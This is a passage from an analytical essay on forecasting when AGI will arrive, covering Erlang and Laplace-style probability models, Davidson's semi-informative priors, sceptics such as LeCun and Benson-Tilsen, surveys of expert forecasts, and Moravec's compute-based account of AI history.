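The length of the wait depends on how many ideas are missing and how quickly they come. In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling it with Erlang distributions, which describe the time until several random events have happened one after another. If *n* ideas are missing and they arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of having them all within *t* years is:

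P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!]

He didn't put numbers into the model. The table below uses two rates, one advance about every ten years and one every year or two, to match the two classes of advance that 80,000 Hours distinguishes.

| Missing ideas | Chance within 5 years, at 10 years per idea | Median wait | Chance within 5 years, at 2 years per idea | Median wait |
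|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 7 years | 92% | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 9% | 17 years | 71% | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 1.4% | 27 years | 46% | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 0.02% | 47 years | 11% | 9.3 years |

Three missing ideas could therefore mean a wait of about five years or about 27. The table also raises a problem for Benson-Tilsen, who writes that he has "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI requires. At ten years per idea, even a one-in-ten chance that only one idea is missing gives a 4% chance of AGI within five years from that possibility alone. To stay below 4% overall, he has to think that the ideas come more slowly, that turning them into a working system takes years, or that the companies are looking in the wrong place.

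Benson-Tilsen thinks the ideas come slowly. He says most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one, and only a genius has several. He also thinks the AI companies aren't working on these ideas, so tripling the companies' speed wouldn't help much. He makes the same objection to forecasts based on growth in computing power, such as Aschenbrenner's. Rapid growth in computing power makes AGI more likely each year only if the other necessary inputs are growing too, and he sees no comparable growth in the number of people thinking deeply about intelligence.

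Demski asked why he should expect AGI to depend on ideas of that kind. In his experience, a programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of modest improvements. Recent progress in AI also seems an obvious guide to future progress, unless there is some reason to exclude it.

Benson-Tilsen replied that if the number of horses pulling a carriage had doubled from one to two to four to eight, someone might have predicted a horse-drawn carriage that could move a skyscraper. People did go on to build far more powerful vehicles, but they needed several other inventions first. Demski accepted most of this but thought that the choice of method matters less in AI. He suggested that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, would do about as well as deep learning if people had put as much ingenuity and computing power into them. This is a strong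 claim, and he gave no evidence for it in the dialogue. If he is wrong, the field might need a different method, and steady progress with the current one would be a poor guide to when that method will appear.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for treating an early success as proof of a continuous path to the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, returned to the idea in 2012. As Mitchell quotes him, he said AI researchers believed that their work had always lain on "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so even a trivial improvement looked like progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

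Mitchell found the same way of talking in later decades, when people described Deep Blue as a first step, then IBM's question-answering system Watson, and then GPT-3. Benson-Tilsen criticises the related habit of saying that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory or self-play (learning by competing against copies of oneself). In *Views on when AGI comes*, he points out that the first working version of something is seldom the most powerful one. For example, a program that teaches itself a board game uses self-play, but children's play is a much richer form of it.

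The fallacy is a fault in an inference, so pointing it out doesn't prove that language models won't lead to general intelligence. Some early successes are first steps towards a distant goal. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and sixteen years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. But no improvement to the aeroplane would have got it to the Moon, because there is no air on the way to hold it up. To tell which of these goals was within reach, people needed to know how aeroplanes stay up, not just how quickly flights were getting longer.

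Dreyfus and Mitchell were mainly criticising the step from narrow success to general intelligence, and language models aren't narrow in the way Deep Blue was. In 2020 GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. This was at least a partial answer to Mitchell's complaint that machines struggle to use what they have learned in new situations. Demski argues that language models are far more general than all other AI systems.

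However, this breadth might simply come from the training data. A model trained on text about nearly everything will be able to do many things, whether or not it could master a subject that nobody had written about. Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI's performances can be novel and useful, better than a human's, or based on an understanding that carries over between fields, but never all of these together. So few-shot learning is good evidence that language models aren't another Deep Blue, but much weaker evidence that they can reach AGI.

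### The record of early predictions

People who think the hardest part is still ahead often point out how wrong earlier optimists were, and Mitchell collects some of their forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, said that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Simon's deadline passed in 1980, Shannon's in 1976 and, if a generation is thirty years, Minsky's in 1997.

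These men were famous and unusually bold, and not everyone in the field agreed with them. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Almost all thought a machine with the intelligence of an adult human was at least twenty years away, and they divided roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Those who chose fifty were predicting 2022, the year before GPT-4. That was still too early by most of the stricter definitions of AGI, but it was a far more sensible answer than Simon's.

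The survey is evidence against the common joke that AI experts have always thought AGI was twenty years away. It also suggests that the best-known forecasts are unrepresentative, since people remember a famous scientist's bold prediction more readily than a cautious answer to a questionnaire.

It is harder to judge how much the failures should count against today's forecasts. Predictions that AGI would arrive by 1980 were wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or 2100, so they are relevant mainly if people are now making the same mistake. Simon and Minsky had seen programs do things that people find hard, such as proving theorems and solving puzzles, and they expected the rest to follow. Mitchell explains that it didn't because seeing, walking and chatting involve much more than people notice, since people find them easy. A forecast today that relies on exam results is open to the same objection.

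Rapid progress can surprise sceptics too. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions, along with self-driving cars and household robots, among the technologies that had turned out much harder to build than many people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. This illustrates how quickly a long-standing difficulty can be overcome, though Mitchell hadn't predicted that such companions were far off.

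### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun thinks, more specifically, that AI still needs world models, which are internal models of how the world works that let a system predict what its actions will do before it takes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943 and to Edward Tolman's 1948 experiments, in which rats learned a maze and then took shortcuts they had never walked.

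In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants systems that learn intuitive physics from sources such as video, keep a consistent memory, and plan their actions towards a goal. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build them. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there in April 2026 that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS".

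His evidence is mostly about the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his claim that language models are essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data, which he thinks is why household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere do not exist. This is a serious objection if AGI has to act in the physical world. Like Brooks's argument, it matters less for a forecast such as Aschenbrenner's, which is about an AI that does research at a computer.

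Fortune (2025) also quotes LeCun making a narrower claim about large language models (LLMs): "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Many people who expect AGI soon could agree with that. Demski, for example, didn't expect bigger training runs alone to be enough by 2030. The disagreement is about whether developers can make the necessary changes by adding to language models, as they did with training on checkable problems, or have to start again with something else.

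LeCun thinks that systems which generate text one piece at a time lack world models in principle. Researchers still dispute this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews evidence on both sides. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that a language model is already a very limited world model, so he rejects the choice between the two. The model's world consists of sequences of text, and its only action is to add another piece to the end. LeCun's preferred design predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact text or image. Dubois places methods that researchers are already trying between language models and this design. These include predicting several pieces of text at once and predicting a summary of what will follow.

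If he is right, developers could move towards LeCun's design gradually. But a gradual path can still be long, and Dubois admits that each step gives up some of what made language models successful. These models can learn from the whole internet without anyone labelling the data, and engineers have designed the Transformer around predicting text. A system gradually loses both advantages as it moves towards predicting abstract descriptions.

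LeCun's dates are less extreme than his language. In a 2024 interview he said carrying out his plan would take at least a decade and probably much more, which puts human-level AI in 2034 at the earliest. He has told people to distrust anyone, himself included, who claims to have the secret of AGI and promises it within ten years. 80,000 Hours, which is much more optimistic about current methods, thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035. LeCun's earliest date falls just within that period, though he thinks the true date is probably much later.

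### Is AGI by 2032 almost impossible?

Some sceptics are far more confident. In an online debate in October 2025, one of them put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The definition was strict, requiring an AGI to match humans in reliability, creativity, handling new problems and learning from little data. The sceptic argued that benchmarks favour tasks a program can grade, that language models were doing poorly at practical work, and that the benefits of scaling were shrinking. The sceptic expected something better than language models to come eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI in seven years.

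The evidence about practical work is a year old, which in this field makes it a poor guide to what the systems can do now. The claim about how long a new approach takes has held up better, and it drew the best reply. A critic argued that in 2018 it would have sounded absurd to predict that an approach found in a handful of little-known papers would, within seven years, produce programs that passed doctoral exams in many subjects, yet this happened. The critic also doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but saw no reason to put a new approach's chance of getting there in seven years below about 50%. Its developers would also start with far more computing power and better software than anyone had in 2018.

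The sceptic answered that seven years of work on language models hadn't produced AGI, that much of the software might not suit a different approach, and that backpropagation, invented in 1970, took 41 years to lead to the breakthrough of deep learning. The sceptic also said that unusual ideas struggle to get funding, but that looks weaker now that LeCun's company has raised more than a billion dollars, as Brown University reports. The two historical cases don't settle much, because they differ widely in length and neither ended in AGI. They allow for a long wait but don't support odds of a thousand to one.

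When the critic pressed for a reason, the sceptic said the estimate was an intuition from watching the field. The sceptic also claimed at least 95% confidence in it, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it is wrong. If the right figure in that case were 10%, the overall chance would be about 0.5%, five times the stated limit. Someone can believe that important ideas are missing and still think AGI by 2032 is much more likely than that. Benson-Tilsen, for example, holds that view and gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years of 2023.

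## The argument that elapsed time supports only a wide range of dates

Scott Alexander thinks most of the route to AGI is behind us, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that the hardest part is still ahead. Both rely on a view of how research into intelligence works. Other forecasters start without one and ask what to expect knowing only that people have tried to build AGI for about seventy years and, by the stricter definitions, haven't succeeded. They conclude that this history only slightly lowers the chance of AGI soon, and that the possible dates run from the next few years to well beyond 2100.

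### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for something that has failed every time. Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* applied it to AGI at the start of 2021, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

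Treat each year as a trial that succeeds with some fixed probability p. We don't know p, so before the first trial we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, it is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more years will fail when n have failed already. The chance of success within those m years is therefore:

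P = 1 − (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For a single year, this is 1/(n + 2). Apart from the added 1, the general formula matches Lindy's Law, which Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm. Davidson counted the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 as failures, which gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

He doesn't trust this result. By the same rule, the people at the Dartmouth workshop should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and 91% within ten years, although very ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The early numbers also depend on the length of each trial. With two-year trials the chance within ten years would have been 83%, and with one-month trials 99%. Trial length hardly matters after many failures, but the forecast still depends on an absurdly optimistic starting estimate.

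Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month. That would be a silly guess because we know how long buildings usually last. We also know something about how long ambitious technologies usually take.

### A more realistic starting point

To use that knowledge, Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2. In the general version, the chance of success in the year after n failures is 1/(n + 1/f), so the chance that this year also fails is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). When we multiply these fractions together for m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves:

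P = 1 − (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the full version of Davidson's report, explains f in terms of imaginary observations. A forecaster who chooses f = 1/300 starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Seventy years of real failure then reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The forecaster thought from the beginning that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, so those seventy years are not very surprising.

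The choice of f therefore matters more than anything else in the model. Davidson bases it on four comparisons.

| AGI compared with | What the comparison suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established sciences | At least a 5% chance in the first 50 years, so f of at least about 1/1000 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | f of at most 1/100 | Some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | At most 9% by 2036 | Little |
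| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% by 2036 | Least |

Science has a good record with ambitious goals. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. Davidson admits that such examples leave out the failures. The record of transformative technologies gives more reason for caution, because he counts only two in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. He assumes that such changes are more likely in years when technology improves faster, which puts the chance of one in 1957 between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40. AGI would be only one possible change of this kind, so its chance should be lower.

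He put f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. This gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, with a range of 1 to 9%. He calls the inputs highly subjective and expects others to choose different ones.

### Does it matter when the count starts?

The table of starting points near the beginning gave very different lengths for the route to GPT-4. The formula lets us check how much these differences matter. Suppose, for example, that 2026 ends without AGI, and take the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

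| Count starts with | Failed years | f = 1/2 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Deep learning's win, 2012 | 14 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 50% | 8.5% | 3.1% |

With Laplace's value of 1/2, changing the starting date from 1956 to 2017 quadruples the chance. With a value of 1/300, the same change makes hardly any difference, because 299 imaginary failures outweigh either nine or seventy real ones. The starting date therefore matters much only if one began by thinking AGI would be easy. Coefficient Giving found the same pattern when it calculated the chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036. Under Laplace's rule, that chance was 7% if the count started in 1800 and 43% if it started in 2000.

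Davidson also tried counting from 5000 BC, after allowing for the slower progress of technology in ancient times. This lowered his higher estimates towards 5%, but not much further. He concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 is a reason not to put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 15%, but doesn't justify going below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must either have expected AGI to be extremely hard before research began or be using evidence about the research itself.

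Later research builds on earlier research, so it isn't like a lottery with one draw a year. A reader of one explanation of the model objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial". Davidson tested versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success started much lower in these versions, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because these versions make no assumption about how many steps remain, so in 2020 there might have been just one left. He tried only a few such models and doesn't claim that the agreement holds for all of them. Someone who is confident that three big ideas are missing has information that Davidson deliberately left out, and should use something like the Erlang model that Benson-Tilsen suggested.

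Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that forecasters must also choose how firmly to hold the starting estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. In Davidson's usual version, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/200. A forecaster who begins with ten imaginary successes instead of one, and ten times as many imaginary observations in total, would lower the chance only to 1/110. Elapsed time would matter even less to someone that sure of how hard AGI is.

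### Counting research instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research today ought to count for more. Davidson allows for this in a second version of his model by counting every 4% growth in the number of researchers as one trial, since a typical field grows by about that much each year. His sources for AI give growth rates from 3% to 21%. He prefers 11%, the average annual growth in peer-reviewed papers over the previous twenty years, which amounts to nearly three trials a year. This doubles his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

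A third version counts the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. Davidson assumed, based on his reading of an OpenAI study of image recognition, that 5% more computation helps about as much as 1% more researchers. A trial is then a 20% increase in computation, and the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 15%. He combined all three versions, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and estimated an overall chance of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35%.

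If we apply Laplace's rule to research effort without lowering f, the results are far more dramatic. Let E be all the effort so far and S the additional effort, and divide both into a very large number of tiny trials. The chance of success during the additional effort becomes:

P = S / (E + S)

This rule is scale-invariant, meaning that only the ratio of S to E matters, not their unit. It gives an even chance of success before the total effort doubles. If effort has always grown by 20% a year, the next doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.2, or about 3.8 years.

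One reader of Davidson's report reached the same figure differently. If the number of people interested in AGI grows exponentially until someone builds it, about half of them will live during the last doubling. Anyone who knows nothing else about their place in the sequence should then give even odds to being in that half. This reasoning would be right for about half of the people who ever used it, but only because most of them would live near the end, and it would be wrong for everyone who used it in the first few decades.

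To turn doublings into years, we need to know how fast AI research has grown, and the available counts give very different rates. *Position* (2024), a paper on negative results in machine learning, reports that the number of AI-related publications a little more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000. It also gives a narrower count, which had been doubling roughly every 23 months and reached about 4,000 papers a month in 2023. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found that the number of AI preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, had grown about tenfold every six years. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates.

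| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to double | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in a typical field | 4% | 18 years | 32% |
| AI publications, 2010 to 2021 | about 7% | 11 years | 47% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers to 2019 | 11% | 6.6 years | 65% |
| The illustration above | 20% | 3.8 years | 84% |
| Monthly AI papers to 2023 | 44% | 1.9 years | 97% |
| AI preprints to 2019 | 47% | 1.8 years | 98% |

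Research effort may grow at a different rate from the number of papers. Some of the growth in preprints probably came from researchers getting used to posting their work online. The 20% in the illustration lies between the slow and fast growth rates in these counts, but none of these sources measured it.

The percentages in the last column are not credible, because the rule behind them has already failed badly. Someone who used it in 1999 and correctly predicted that AI research would grow by 11% a year would have given AGI an 88% chance of arriving by 2019. The rule does even worse with computation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the total doubles in seven months, so the rule would give AGI even odds of arriving before next summer. If we count calendar years from 1956 instead,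 the even-odds date is 2097.

Davidson's model avoids this because it doesn't assume that doubling the effort will probably produce AGI. If AI research grew by 11% a year from 1956 to 2020, he counts 176 failed trials, and another doubling would add about 18. With f at 1/300, that doubling has less than a 4% chance of producing AGI, compared with 50% under the scale-invariant rule. Measuring the past in research raises the estimated probability of AGI soon, but the size of the increase still depends on how hard we initially thought AGI would be.

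### Do ideas get harder to find?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The likely reason progress did not speed up is that people find the easy ideas first. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of researchers accompanied about twenty years of steady progress.

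This supports Davidson's decision to count percentage growth instead of hours of work. If AI research had grown by 11% a year from 1956 to 2023, it would have doubled about ten times before GPT-4. Ten more years of growth at 20% would add between two and three doublings, about a quarter as many. Those ten years would contain five times as many hours of research as all the years before them, but would add only 15% in calendar time. If Bloom's finding applies to AI, a quarter is probably the closest of the three estimates.

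Adding many researchers at once may help even less, since they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a hundred times as much research effort over one year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects ideas to become harder to find in AI, as they have in other fields, but argues that automated researchers could more than make up for this.

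Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for the same effect within AI. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and counted a noun as an idea if at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years. The share of new ideas rose after the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 and again after the Transformer, but later fell each time. They also fitted a curve that biologists use for animal populations, which grow until they reach the limit their environment can support. Each breakthrough raised this limit for ideas, but the number in use later dropped below it, slightly after 2012 and steeply after the Transformer. They say the evidence since 2022 is too limited for a firm conclusion.

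Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas, because a much better training method might not need a new noun, and a new product name might add a noun without adding an idea. But the study also found that the field's attention had narrowed sharply. When researchers moved between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% of the moves ended in AI. On a scale from 0 (all keywords are equally common) to 1 (only one keyword is used), the concentration of keywords in papers hardly changed from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

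The narrowing matters most if AGI requires something other than language models. When new researchers work on improving the same kind of system, the number of directions explored grows more slowly than the field does. If Benson-Tilsen and LeCun are right that something is missing, the field will probably take longer to find it than its growth suggests. People who expect developers to reach AGI by adding to language models have less reason to discount that growth.

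### What these forecasts leave out

Davidson describes his forecast as what a person would predict if they had gone into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person hears how many researchers there are, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They have never heard of GPT-4, because the model leaves out how capable current systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson says that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought that including it would lower his probability of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were still so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 roughly halved his probability of AGI by 2036.

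The same evidence could raise the estimate today, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. Someone who starts from Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and moves to 50% must think that AI's present abilities are about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Aschenbrenner would probably agree. Benson-Tilsen's point about the missing update suggests that these abilities are almost equally likely either way.

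The sceptic in the October 2025 debate put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The model gives about 0.65% for those seven years, even with f at 1/1000, the bottom of Davidson's range, and trials counted in calendar years. So the long history of failure can't justify the sceptic's figure, and most of the argument for it has to come from what today's systems can't do.

### Broad timelines

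In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord reached a similarly wide range of dates for a different reason. He argued that most people should have "broad timelines", forecasts that take a long range of dates seriously, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed about AGI for years, and they bring evidence from different fields that no one person can judge. Ord thinks that settling on a few particular years would require being very sure that you see things more clearly than equally capable people who disagree with you.

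Ord adds that experts' forecasts are broader than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AGI very soon. The most likely year in his forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea whether AGI would come next year or six presidential terms from now.

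Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting when AI will both be capable of taking over the world if its goals were wrong and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One reader complained that people could argue for years about whether AI had passed such a vague threshold. Ord agreed that it was vague but thought a precise one would be less useful. For example, if the test is whether AI can do 99% of remote jobs, the date may depend on a few jobs that people prefer to give to humans.

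Another reader agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still concentrate on the early dates, because fewer people are working on the problem now, early AGI would be more dangerous, and plans for the near future are easier to make. Someone who accepted Ord's forecast could agree with this argument, since it is about where to direct effort. But the reader also disagreed about the probabilities, giving AI research about a 25% chance of being fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader wrote that other experts' opinions hardly changed these numbers.

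That second disagreement is harder to settle. If one forecaster has better evidence, averaging their view with everyone else's makes the forecast worse. But people on both sides believe they have better evidence, and nobody has yet been able to check many AGI forecasts against the outcome. Ord's advice seems sensible for anyone who can't tell which side is right. Even a forecast as broad as his is incompatible with odds of a thousand to one against AGI by 2032, and with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI equal to a nation of highly intelligent people would almost certainly come by 2030.

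### How forecasts have moved

Direct forecasts take into account what AI systems can do, and they have changed far more than elapsed time could explain. Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed existing forecasts in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* The best survey he found had asked some of the most cited AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He noticed that the typical forecast had been getting later by about a year every year. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will come tend to say ten to fifty years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident.

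Since then, forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over roughly five years. In Davidson's model, another year without AGI slightly lowers its chance, so this shift must come from the evidence he left out. It shows that the new systems impressed people, but not necessarily that AGI is near.

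The table below gives some median dates with their definitions. The dates are not strictly comparable because the forecasters answered different questions at different times.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in the forecast Ord cites | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | 2032 |
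| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

A single date leaves out most of what these forecasters believe. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors began writing *AI 2027*, his median was 2027. By the time they published, it had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Ord worries that people will treat the forecast as refuted if 2027 passes without the predicted events, although the forecasters thought a later date quite likely.

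The forecasts of the best-known optimists and pessimists have also moved closer together. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil both forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but their ranges overlapped a good deal. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

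## Whether the early decades were spent waiting for faster computers

AI research may have taken seventy years to reach GPT-4 because intelligence is hard to understand, or because computers were too slow. If the reason was slow computers, the long wait is weak evidence of how hard the remaining work is. In the 1990s, when many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, the roboticist Hans Moravec attributed the lack of progress to slow computers.

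### Moravec's lost decades

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

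AI researchers had nothing close to that. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding shrank and was then split among more research groups, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second in 1990, about the same as in 1960. Moravec concluded that the field had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs could soon recognise speech and steer vehicles over long distances.

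Chess programmers were an exception, because computer companies lent them their biggest machines throughout. Their programs improved steadily for forty years, which Moravec attributes to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could examine.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his teacher John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, disagreed with him and thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

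Computers have since become about as fast as Moravec predicted. He expected machines with the power of a brain to become cheap in the 2020s. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, does roughly ten times as many simple operations a second as he estimated the brain does. H100s cost far more than the $1,000 he had in mind, but AI companies own large numbers of them.

This success causes a problem for Moravec's argument. At his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. GPT-4's training took about 200 times as many, yet GPT-4 still lacked much of what a thirty-year-old can do. Either his figure is far too low or AI developers were short of something besides computing power. He had already raised the figure a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. It also assumes very efficient programs, which researchers have to invent.

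### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a broader conclusion from the same history. He argues that "general methods that leverage computation" have beaten all others by a large margin. Researchers usually began by building their own knowledge into a program. This was satisfying and helped at first, but the improvements levelled off, and eventually a simpler method that used far more computation won.

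He gives four examples. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton thinks researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if computers would never get faster, when in fact computers became much faster in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

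If Sutton is right, the field later discarded much of the work of its early decades, and those years should count for less when we judge how hard AGI is. But more computation didn't help until someone found a method that could use it. Search and learning are such methods, and so is self-play, which he says was important in Go. He also accepts that vision networks still have some human insight built in, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image.

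Sutton's examples are also all problems that researchers had largely solved by 2019. They show what worked on those problems, but they would not include a problem that still needs an idea nobody has had.

### Training compute before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation it took to train 123 milestone AI systems.

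| Period | Systems in the trend | Time for training compute to double | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest systems | 16 | 10 months | 8 to 17 months |

Sevilla and colleagues put the largest systems in a separate group because companies began training them with 10 to 100 times as much computation as the existing trend implied, but they aren't confident that the division is real. The change around 2010 is much clearer. Training compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude in the 58 years before 2010, and by about eleven more in the 13 years from then to GPT-4.

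These figures don't fit Moravec's account very well. Doubling every 21 months from 1960 to 1990 amounts to a 120,000-fold increase, yet he says AI researchers' machines barely changed. Longer training runs could explain part of the difference, since a computer does 2.6 million times as much work in a month as in a second. Nineteen systems are also too few to show what an ordinary laboratory had. By either account, researchers in those decades had a tiny fraction of the computation that went into GPT-4.

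Growth has stayed fast since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computation grows about fivefold a year for the systems that use the most of it. *From AGI to ASI* estimates fourfold, which it attributes to chips that deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year and to spending that grows 2.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly 70% of that growth has therefore come from higher spending.

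### GPT-4 on a supercomputer of 1998

Suppose a team in the late 1990s had received complete instructions for building GPT-4. 80,000 Hours uses a figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for its training, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the best supercomputers could do a trillion calculations a second. The training would have taken:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 2 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 630,000 years

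Even GPT-2 would have taken about 127 years to train. On the machines that AI laboratories used until 1990, GPT-4 would have taken 630 billion years, more than forty times the age of the universe.

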